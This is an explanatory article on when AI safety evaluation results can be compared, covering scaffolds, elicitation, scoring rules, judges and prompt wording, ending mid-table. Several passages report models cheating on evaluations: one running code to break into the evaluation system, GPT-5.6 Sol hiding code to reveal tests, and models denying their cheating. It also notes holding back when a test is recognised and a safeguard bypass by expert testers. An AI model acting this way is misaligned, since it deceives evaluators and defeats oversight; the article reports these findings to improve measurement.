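# When the results of two AI safety evaluations can be compared

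## What it means for two evaluation results to be comparable

An AI safety evaluation is a test that helps people judge how dangerous an AI model is. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. Propensity evaluations measure how a model tends to behave when it could act otherwise, such as how often it deceives a user. Safeguard evaluations measure how well protections against misuse hold up. Developers, governments and independent testers run all of these, and they usually compare a result with the score of an earlier model, a competitor's model or a limit that a company has promised not to exceed.

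Take an invented case. In March a laboratory tests a model on 100 questions about hazardous biology, and the model gets 40% right. In September the successor gets 55%. Between the two dates the testers have rewritten the prompt and built a new scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns (some authors call it a harness). They have also raised the inference budget, meaning the tokens, attempts or time that the model may spend on each question. The successor may well be more capable. But some or all of the 15 points could have another source:

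- The new prompt explains the task better, or supplies background information (a role, a document, a hint) that the old one lacked.
- The new scaffold lets the model search files, keep notes or retry after an error.
- The larger budget buys more reasoning or more attempts.
- The testers replaced some questions, or repaired broken ones that had a wrong answer key or a missing file.
- A new judge, the language model or person that grades the answers, marks more generously. Or the testers now count the best of five attempts where they used to take the average.
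- The March model knew some answers but refused to give them, while the successor ran with its safeguards off.
- The successor met the questions in its training data, or found the answers on the web during the test. Evaluators call this contamination.
- The successor found a shortcut that earns points without doing the task, which evaluators call reward hacking.
- The March model recognised the test and held back.
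- The company hosting the March model ran a compressed version of it, or a filter blocked some requests before they reached the model.
- The testers tuned the September prompt on the same questions whose score they then reported.
- Chance favoured the successor. With 100 questions, the gap between two such scores has a standard error of about 7 points.

Several of these effects are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Reward hacking can distort a result even more. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.4, METR's estimate was about 13 hours based on raw successes and about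 6 hours after discounting those won by reward hacking, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

Reports often mix their own scores with scores copied from other reports. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight reran the rival models under one setup. A team sometimes has to copy scores because it cannot run the other model, but readers then need to know which scores were copied.

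### A score depends on the model and the setup

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, break an evaluation into parts. It has a target (the ability in question and the purpose of measuring it), a task, a system under test with its operating conditions, and the inputs that the system receives. An evaluator applies criteria to the output, a metric turns the verdicts into a number, and an analysis follows. The setup is everything about a run except the model: the items (single questions, tasks or scenarios), their wording, the background information, the scaffold, the budget and the scoring. A score depends on both:

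score = f(model, setup) + chance

Metrology, the science of measurement, uses the same form. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) applies it directly to machine learning, treating a measured value as a function of the quantity of interest, the object measured, the time and a set of conditions.

In the invented case the model and the setup changed together, so the two scores alone cannot separate their contributions. Suppose the laboratory went back and ran the two missing combinations:

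| | March setup | September setup |
|---|---|---|
| March model | 40% | 52% |
| Successor | 50% | 55% |

The successor leads by 10 points in the March setup and by 3 in the September one. The new setup adds 12 points to the older model's score and only 5 to the successor's, perhaps because the scaffold helps the older model with some things the successor already does without it. So there is no single answer to how much better the successor is. As *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* points out, readers take a number like this as a fact about the model, about the field's progress on the benchmark, or about the complete agent. Only the last reading is well defined without further work.

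### Comparable for which claim

Whether two evaluation results are comparable depends on the claim they are meant to support. They are comparable if the differences in setup could not change the conclusion about that claim, or if evaluators know what effect those differences had.

Two results can be comparable even when their setups differ a good deal. If the successor had scored 55% on a smaller budget than its predecessor's, evaluators could still conclude that it does better, since a smaller budget seldom helps, but they couldn't say by how much. The size of the gap also matters. If earlier trials show that rewording the prompt changes scores on this test by at most 4 points, a difference in wording could explain a 2-point lead but not a 15-point one. Evaluators can also subtract the effect of a difference if they have measured it. If the new setup adds 12 points to the old model's score,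 3 points of the 15-point lead can be attributed to the new model, and any uncertainty about the 12 also applies to the 3.

*Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar standard to shortcuts that save computing power. It compares each cheaper protocol with a full reference run and checks whether the evidence for a conclusion stays stable, even if the scores differ. It sets no universal margin because the acceptable tolerance depends on the application. For example, a three-point difference may matter little in a general ranking but a great deal if it moves a model past a safety limit.

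Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*. They want evaluators to declare beforehand what they are comparing, which components belong to it, and which other factors they will hold fixed or vary on purpose. Any important difference outside that declaration counts as a confound. If two models score 62 and 58 in the same scaffold, the gap supports a claim about the models in that scaffold. If each model ran in an agent built around it, the gap is between two complete systems and cannot be attributed to the models alone.

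The definition above is looser because it allows an undeclared difference if someone has bounded its effect. Evaluators planning a new comparison should declare everything in advance, which protects against excuses invented after the scores are known. But old results usually lack such a declaration, so a bound on the effect is the best that people arguing over them can get. Zhu and colleagues caution that extending their argument to safety evaluations needs further study.

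### What the main safety claims require

OpenAI's playbook, published on 29 May 2026, sorts the claims that evaluations test into three types and assigns a kind of setup to each. OpenAI wrote most of these requirements for a single evaluation. Applied to a pair of results, they come to roughly this:

| Claim | What the two results must share | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can do tasks of this type | Items, scoring, and an equally serious effort to draw out the best performance | Prompt, scaffold, tools and budget, fitted to each system |
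| Controlled comparison: system A outperforms system B | Items, scoring, budget, and one scaffold or a fixed set chosen in advance | The model |
| Safeguard robustness: the protections withstand a given kind of attacker | The attacker's assumed skill and resources, the harmful requests, and the scoring | The safeguards, and the attack that works best against each |

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, scaffolds and budget to draw out what a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which the gains from elicitation matched those from 5 to 20 times more training compute. OpenAI therefore treats avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure when the claim is about what a system can do. When two systems each get their own optimized setup, the company wants the report to label the result a strong-elicitation comparison.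 Evaluators disagree about when this approach is better than using a fixed setup.

Even strong elicitation may not show the most a model can do, which limits comparisons between models. OpenAI notes that in a British test on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do. If one model can do at least 40% of the tasks and another at least 55%, it does not follow that the second can do more, because the first might reach 70% with further effort. The second model's score does show that it can do at least half the tasks, whatever the first model scored.

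Safeguard results depend on the attacker in the same way. Expert testers at the AI Security Institute built a custom scaffold that carried a reusable bypass pattern from turn to turn, and used it to get forbidden cyber content from GPT-5.5 on every harmful request OpenAI had supplied. If amateurs had failed to break an earlier model in an afternoon, the two results together would not show that the safeguards had weakened. Capability and safeguard tests also score the same refusal differently, since it lowers a capability score but counts as a success for a safeguard.

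### Why propensity evaluations remain open

In a footnote, OpenAI leaves open how outside testers should evaluate misalignment or propensity, and calls for more work on how scaffolds affect such tests. This is understandable, because "strongest performance" has no obvious meaning for a tendency. A tester who presses a model until it deceives someone learns that pressure can make it deceive, but not how often it deceives people without pressure.

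Using a fixed setup makes results easier to compare, but they still depend on which situations are tested. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that must choose the pot with more money but has a preference for red. If the red pot holds $100, a slight preference is enough to make the system choose wrongly when the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong one is enough when the blue pot holds $200. A mildly biased model might therefore choose wrongly 80% of the time in a test with 80 close calls and 20 easy ones. The same model would then choose wrongly only 20% of the time in a test with 20 close calls and 80 easy ones.

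Their remedy starts from standard test theory, where the probability of success on an item rises steadily with ability:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the S-shaped logistic function. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. For example, a system can fail a task by being too cautious or not cautious enough. The factor A scales the peak to 1. Because the formula accounts for each situation's demands, evaluators could in principle compare estimates of θ from tests with different mixtures of situations, which they cannot do with raw rates.

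The researchers tested this on six model families and found that estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it. They deliberately induced the tendencies they studied, such as colour preference, risk aversion and introversion. No one has yet shown that deception or sabotage fits the same curve, so two propensity rates from different sets of situations are weak grounds for saying that a model has become better or worse behaved.

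### Scoring and generation

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten government members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan. Its July 2026 *Best Practice* separates the generation of answers, which covers prompt format and inference settings, from their scoring, which covers criteria, marking guides and graders. *Best Practice* recommends that scoring always be comparable. How strictly to standardise generation depends on the purpose, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly reveal little about what the model could do with a better one.

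Under this rule, the laboratory in the invented case may keep its new prompt if it wants to know what the successor can do, but it may not have a more lenient judge grade only the September answers. A practical reason to be stricter about scoring is that differences in scoring are easier to remove. If the laboratory kept the March answers, the September judge can grade them too. Removing a difference in generation requires running the old model again, and its developer may have withdrawn it.

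The network wrote this guidance for automated tests, mostly of capability. The guidance excludes safeguard and propensity evaluations and leaves problems specific to agents to other documents, so it only partly covers a hazard test that uses a scaffold.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft offers voluntary practices for defining objectives, selecting benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty and avoid applying a score beyond its intended scope. For test design, it lists comparability, likeness to real use, cost control and performance optimization, its term for elicitation.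 Comparability and optimization conflict when two models need different prompts to perform their best, so an evaluator who follows the draft still has to decide which to prioritise.

Comments on NIST's draft closed on 31 March 2026. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December, and the network's July document still links to the initial draft. The NIST centre that wrote the draft has since changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The network's agreement with NIST is not independent confirmation, because the network names the draft as a guide for its own design principles.

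### Repeating a run and reproducing a finding

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to add reliability as a design principle. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and reports that the same agent often produces different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. A single run may therefore misrepresent what a model does even in the setup tested. Evaluators can repeat the run to learn by how much, but this does not show whether a finding holds in other setups.

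The meaning of "reproducibility" varies between fields. In metrology, repeatability is how close measurements are when taken under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how close they are when the place, the operators or the instruments change. The Association for Computing Machinery uses "reproducibility" for results that a different team obtains with the same experimental setup. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares these definitions. The metrological usage suits evaluations better because it focuses on which conditions changed. In this usage, repeating a run means keeping every known condition the same, and reproducing a finding means getting it again after deliberately changing some of them.

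Belz shows how hard it can be to repeat a result. Several teams tried to repeat the test of a program that grades language learners' essays. Four scores, including the original, came from conditions as close to identical as the teams could manage, yet they ranged from 0.680 to 0.726 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many in the field would have considered an improvement of that size impressive. One researcher ran the same code with the same random seed in two computing environments and got 0.680 and 0.722. Belz therefore recommends first measuring the spread under constant conditions, then varying a condition and using the increase in spread to estimate the effect of the change.

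The laboratory could start by running the March model five more times in the March setup. If the scores stayed between 37% and 43%, run-to-run variation would hardly explain a 15-point gap. The laboratory would not know whether the successor also leads with a different scaffold or judge until it ran both models under those conditions, which Zhu and colleagues would have it declare beforehand. If the lead then disappeared, the first comparison would still hold for the first scaffold, and the laboratory would have to drop only the general claim about the models. If a repeat run of the March model scored 50% in what looked like the March setup, the laboratory would have to suspect that an unrecorded condition had changed.

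## Matching the questions and the scoring

Before the laboratory in the invented case can compare 55% with 40%, it has to know that both models answered the same questions and were scored by the same rule. Two evaluations can share a benchmark name and still use different questions or scoring rules.

### The same items

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines tests of jailbreaking, which means using special prompts to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The usual datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use just part of one. Studies cited in the paper used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts. Some teams cut the set to save computing power, others to concentrate on harder prompts or to drop poor ones, and many do not say which prompts they kept. Two studies that name the same dataset can therefore share few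 prompts.

Even a random sample of this size leaves a wide margin of error. If an attack works on 75 of 150 prompts, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. A sample chosen for difficulty also pushes the score in one direction. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, while its successor gets 95% and 40%. Their scores then depend on the mix:

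| | 60 easy, 40 hard | 40 easy, 60 hard |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 66% | 54% |
| Successor | 73% | 62% |

The older model scores 12 points lower on the harder test because the mix of questions is different. The successor is better at both kinds of question, but comparing its 62% on the harder test with the older model's 66% on the easier one would make it look worse.

When two tests use different questions, evaluators who have the result for each question can score both models on only the questions the tests share. If too few questions overlap, they can calculate separate rates for easy and hard questions and give those rates the same weights for both models. This works only if "hard" means the same thing in both tests. Evaluators who have only the two total scores can't use either method. The same problem arises when a benchmark is updated, and OpenAI notes that METR re-evaluated models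 after METR enlarged its task suite.

### Answer format

Two tests can also use the same questions but ask for the answers differently. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much this affects safety scores, as well as the effect of putting a model inside a scaffold. The figures below come from the 1 October 2026 version and differ from those in earlier versions.

The study covers six models as they stood in February 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each faced four benchmarks:

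- BBQ, 800 multiple-choice questions about social bias. Some passages do not contain the answer, and then "unknown" is the correct choice.
- TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy test of 500 opinion questions, in which the model can either agree with the user or resist the pressure to do so.
- XSTest and OR-Bench combined, with 375 harmless prompts that the model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse.

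The models answered in four configurations. In the direct configuration, the model receives the question and replies. In ReAct, it can alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, here a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt. In the multi-agent configuration, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the task into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call to a "worker", and combines the results.

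That makes 62,808 runs, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded runs were 2,000 sycophancy answers that were labelled Gemini 3 Pro but came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gringras pre-registered the study, publicly recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. This makes it harder to pick the most striking analysis after seeing the scores. Gringras still made some changes to the plan, adding Mistral Large 2, replacing the main statistical model, and swapping the sycophancy questions after finding that the original ones tested factual knowledge about AI. With the original questions, the study's "sycophancy" score would have measured something different from another team's.

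### What the scaffolds did to the scores

Across the four benchmarks combined, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences fall within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance for calling two results equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the figure to 68.6%, which is 7.3 points below direct answers (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

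The pooled figures average out effects that go in opposite directions. These are the changes in percentage points from the direct configuration, for the same models and questions:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The critic's result on BBQ also depends on the mix of questions. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions whose passage leaves the answer open, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose passage contains the answer. If two teams each used a different one of these question types, one would report that the critic reduces bias and the other would report a serious loss of accuracy.

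Much of the fall under map-reduce may occur because the scaffold usually drops the answer options when it splits a multiple-choice question into parts. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found option markers in 75 of the original inputs but in only 8 of the 423 inputs that reached workers. The final call includes the full question and its options, but the model has to choose among them using answers that workers usually wrote without the options.

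As a check, Gringras gave the answer options back to every worker on 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ questions. Four of the five models regained between 40% and 91% of the score they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, regained none. Gringras also added an instruction to consider the options, so the check does not isolate the effect of losing them.

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the share of answers that resisted the user's pressure from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and raised it from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The average barely moved, which makes map-reduce look harmless. An evaluator who measured the scaffold's effect on one of these models and used it to correct the other's score would make the error larger.

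### Multiple choice against open-ended answers

Because the scaffold had changed the format of the questions, Gringras tested format separately. Five of the models (all but Gemini) answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, giving 4,400 answers. Two of the five question sets were controls: MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and the factual questions about AI that had earlier been mistaken for a sycophancy test.

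| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, except on the AI facts, where the difference could easily be chance. It also changed which model scored higher on sycophancy: GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended form. Adding a fixed number of points therefore can't convert a multiple-choice sycophancy score into an open-ended one, since GPT-5.2 would need about 3 points and Opus about 33. A team with one result in each format has to rerun at least one model to compare the models.

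Half of these answers came from a different kind of map-reduce, in which every worker saw the whole question. This version had almost no effect on the pooled scores within either format, which fits the idea that losing part of the question lowered scores in the main study.

The main weakness of the format experiment is that Gringras scored the two formats by different methods. A program extracted the chosen option from multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The differences therefore reflect both format and scoring. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a blog post on an earlier version, argued that a lenient judge was unlikely to explain the differences, since the MMLU score went down. The October version is more cautious, because the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark and could have been lenient on one and strict on another.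 No human has re-scored the open-ended answers. The question sets are also small, with only 30 questions from TruthfulQA, and Gringras calls the experiment exploratory.

The earlier post reported a BBQ score of 83.0% in multiple-choice form, which made the gap 16.2 points. That gap is more than three times the current estimate.

Gringras also asked whether a single average safety score would still rank models consistently if other benchmarks and scaffolds were used. The generalizability coefficient, which measures this from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (perfect consistency), is estimated at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Only five models had complete data, too few to show whether such an average would be useless or very reliable. The blog post had reported 0.000 and concluded that no composite score had any reliability, which the newer interval does not support. The uncertainty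 is still a good reason not to base a decision about a model's release on one averaged number.

There are other limits on how far the results generalize. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, though map-reduce still lowers safety by 5.6 points when Opus is left out. The scaffolds were simple. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, so the study does not show how much format would change a score for hazardous biology or deception.

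### Reading and judging the answers

A model can answer identical questions in an identical format and still get different scores. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that in late 2024, government testers in the United States, Britain and Singapore each ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on the same model. They got three different results, which they traced to how their programs extracted the answers and to limits on output length.

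Gringras found a similar problem in a side test of commercial agent software. The scoring program looked for a single capital letter, so it recorded a reply beginning "I can determine that" as option I. Fixing this error reduced the gap between two products from 48 points to 15. In the main study, the program took the last answer marker in a reply instead of the first. This rule raised the accuracy of Llama 4, which tends to reason at length before settling on an answer, from 76.7% to 93.0% on one set of BBQ runs.

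Some replies contain no readable answer. If evaluators count those replies as unsafe, Opus 4.6's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks falls by 14.7 points under map-reduce. If they exclude them, it falls by 10.7 points. Gemini 3 Pro's score under ReAct falls by 1.6 points with the first method and rises by 0.6 with the second. Gringras reports both versions, so readers can see how much of a difference depends on unreadable answers.

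The choice of judge matters most for open-ended answers. An early version of the study used a keyword rule to detect refusals, and the later version uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. The two methods agreed weakly on the same 11,622 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The keyword rule tended to misclassify long explanations as partial compliance. It detected leaked information in 160 of 407 cases, compared with 18 for the language model. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

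Two capable judges agree much better. Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict as Gemini 3 Flash on 94.7% of 3,451 graded rows. But if all their disagreements went in one direction, changing the judge would still move a score by about 5 points. So before changing judges, evaluators should check whether the new one is harsher or more lenient on the models they want to compare.

### Refusals and broken questions

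Suppose the March model in the invented case refused 20 of the 100 biology questions and got 40 of the other 80 right. If refusals count as failures, it scores 40%. If the laboratory excludes them, it scores 50%, and the successor's lead shrinks from 15 points to 5. Excluding them assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the rest, which is doubtful when a model refuses the most dangerous questions and those are also the hardest. Without that assumption, its score could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and at 60% it would beat the successor. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples were compromised by refusals, which lets a reader work out this range.

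In tests of refusal, a combined score can hide a change in behaviour. The XSTest and OR-Bench set has three harmless prompts for every harmful one. If a model becomes 10 points less likely to refuse any prompt, its overall score gains 7.5 points from the harmless prompts and loses 2.5 from the harmful ones. It scores 5 points higher even though it helps with harmful requests more often. A similar shift may explain the improvement under map-reduce. GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful prompts also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. Results are easier to compare if each report gives the refusal rates for harmless and harmful prompts separately.

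Broken questions lower a score for reasons unrelated to the model. If ten of the March questions were impossible to answer, the March model got 40 of the 90 answerable questions right, or 44%. The laboratory should remove those ten from both results. It also needs to decide which questions are broken without looking at which models failed them, since testers will search harder for faults in questions that their own model got wrong.

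An impossible task can also provoke misconduct. The AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cybersecurity task so that no model could solve it. The model under test then ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, according to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. If the attempt had worked, a scoring program that checked only for the correct answer would have given the model credit.

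### Reward hacking

METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR changed only how it scored the reward-hacked runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it runs a model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that may contain reward hacking. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether and how to rescore them.

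The same choice had a far larger effect on a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found more cheating by it than by any public model it had evaluated in its ReAct scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR calculated its time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
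| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement, and it warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. The figures still show how using different scoring rules can distort a comparison. If cheating counts as success for both models, the time horizon grows from 13 hours for GPT-5.4 to more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, a factor of over 20. If cheating is disallowed for both, it roughly doubles, from 6 hours to 11.3. But comparing the 13 hours from GPT-5.4's report with the 11.3 from GPT-5.6 Sol's would make the newer model seem slightly less capable.

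None of the three treatments shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task properly, so the result is better read as a cautious estimate. Discarding the runs removes evidence unevenly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data on several long tasks, which matter most for a high time horizon. For comparing two models, the standard method is the most defensible of the three, provided that reviewers looked equally hard for cheating in both. Publishing the raw figure as well lets readers see how much the result depends on the reviewers' judgement.

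AISI measured how often models try to cheat in its own cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system. The institute counts as cheating any action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules and that serves as a shortcut to the goal. A language model reviewed the full record of each run. All five models tested attempted to cheat, at rates that The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives in numbers:

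| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These percentages count attempts to cheat, so subtracting them from a capability score would not correct it. An attempt may fail, and a model may cheat on a task it could have solved anyway. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of them includes a successful cheat.

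Small differences between the models' rates deserve little weight. GPT-5.4's rate, based on 475 runs, has a standard error of about 1.6 points even if the runs are independent. The rates are also lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases, and it may miss more for some models than for others. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote down no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, so the monitor could judge those cases only by the model's actions. Asking the models whether they cheated is no substitute for the monitor, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

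METR adds that the wording of a task's instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A lower cheating rate in a later test may therefore come from clearer rules, a better-behaved model, or a model that hides its cheating better.

### Regrading old answers

Evaluators can regrade old answers under a new scoring rule, without running the model again, if the rule affects only what happens after the model finishes and they kept enough of its output to apply the rule.

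| Change | What evaluators can do with the old run |
|---|---|
| New judge or marking guide | Regrade, if they kept the full answers |
| Corrected answer key | Regrade |
| Refusals excluded instead of failed | Recalculate, if the records separate refusals from wrong answers |
| Broken question removed | Recalculate without it |
| Broken question repaired | Run that question again |
| Cheating disallowed | Regrade, if they kept the record of the model's actions |
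| Multiple choice replaced by open-ended answers | Run again |
| Higher limit on answer length | Run again wherever the old limit cut an answer short |

Tasks that report a score to the model while it works are an exception. GPT-5.6 Sol made trial submissions and learned from the feedback. A different scoring program would have given the model different feedback, and it might then have acted differently, so regrading its final answer would not show what it would have done under the new rule.

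Regrading for cheating has a similar limit. Reviewers can withdraw credit for a shortcut, but the old record doesn't show how the model would have done if the shortcut had been closed. If only a few runs are affected, evaluators can report the result as a range, counting all of those runs as failures for the low end and as successes for the high end. If the range is too wide to settle the comparison, they have to close the shortcut and run those tasks again.

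A language-model judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. When Gringras had the same judge grade a set of saved responses again, it repeated its earlier verdict on 10,683 of 10,870, or 98.3%. If the changed verdicts all went one way, they would shift a score by 1.7 points. It is safer to have one judge grade the old and new answers together, with the models' identities hidden. Gringras removed identifying details from the responses before judging to hide which model wrote them.

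## Matching the wording and the background information

Even if the laboratory in the invented case matches the questions and the scoring, its September prompt still differs from its March one. If the laboratory changed only the wording, with a paraphrase, a new layout or a different order of answer options, both models faced the same task. If it added information, such as a hint, a document, a role, a stated goal or permission to act, the successor faced a different and often easier task.

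Two versions of a prompt differ in information, not just wording, if a competent person given one version would know something that a person given the other wouldn't, or would feel asked or allowed to do something that the other wouldn't. Some cases are borderline. An evaluator who calls a scenario hypothetical is telling the model that nobody will get hurt, though this looks like a change of tone. When in doubt, evaluators should treat a change as one of information, because doing so wrongly wastes a few runs, whereas the opposite mistake leads them to compare scores on different tasks.

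### How far wording moves a score

Epoch AI, a research group, compared how four software libraries present GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Each library words the instructions differently, and their default temperatures (settings that control how random a model's answers are) range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much between runs of the same setup.

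A score near 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so the highest and lowest scores among several settings could easily differ by 6 points by chance alone. But the test was too small to rule out a real effect of 3 or 4 points. Wording therefore probably doesn't explain a 15-point gap on GPQA Diamond, but it could explain a 4-point gap. Epoch AI offers its reassurance only for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks, and warns that prompts can matter much more in tests of agents.

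American, British and Singaporean government testers found larger differences in late 2024, when they ran GSM8K on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in their first joint testing exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore first got 89.9%, while the American team got 96.4% with the same eight worked examples. Aligning the answer extraction and output limits raised Singapore's result to 96.2%. Someone who had seen only the scores might have attributed the gap to the prompts.

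On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the teams varied their prompts on purpose:

| Team | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

These prompts differ in more than wording. The American team spent extra time optimizing its prompt for this test and changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed to its 9.4-point lead over Britain. The institutes reported a distribution of results across prompting strategies to describe the model more fully. In its account of the third joint exercise, which tested agents, UK AISI recalls the lesson that small changes in method can have a large impact.

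Research on paraphrases gives some idea of which changes are risky. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, a 2026 paper covering seven kinds of modification and 11 models, found that rearranging a prompt template was more likely to affect the results than changing a few words. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises earlier work in which larger models coped better with rephrasing. But even high-performing models did much worse on their least favourable prompt. Researchers often could not predict which prompt that would be, so an evaluator can't pick a safe wording just by reading the candidates.

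Evaluators know less about how wording affects propensity tests. In July 2026 a small team reported a five-day project that gave 14 models an honesty test, a test of whether models try to persuade users, and a sycophancy test the team had made itself. A language model wrote 26 variations of the prompts, ranging from typos and formatting changes to changes of sentiment. The team ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation 4 times. Contrary to the team's expectations, deeper changes did not have larger effects across the three tests, nor were more capable models steadier.

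In the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed almost all the models' scores more than repeating the original prompt did. The evidence for this was weaker for honesty and persuasion. The only consistent effect was that framing a prompt as hypothetical increased sycophancy, mainly in the less capable models. This framing arguably changes the information as well as the wording.

The project was too small to measure the effect of any single paraphrase. It used only two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion, and three for sycophancy. With four runs of a yes-or-no measure, one different answer moves the rate by 25 percentage points. The results are a reason to check wording in propensity tests, but evaluators can't use them to correct an old score.

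### Using a family of paraphrases

Evaluators can measure the effect of wording by writing several prompts that carry the same information and running both models on all of them. Suppose the laboratory does this with five wordings and gets these invented scores:

| Wording | March model | Successor | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 52% | 12 |
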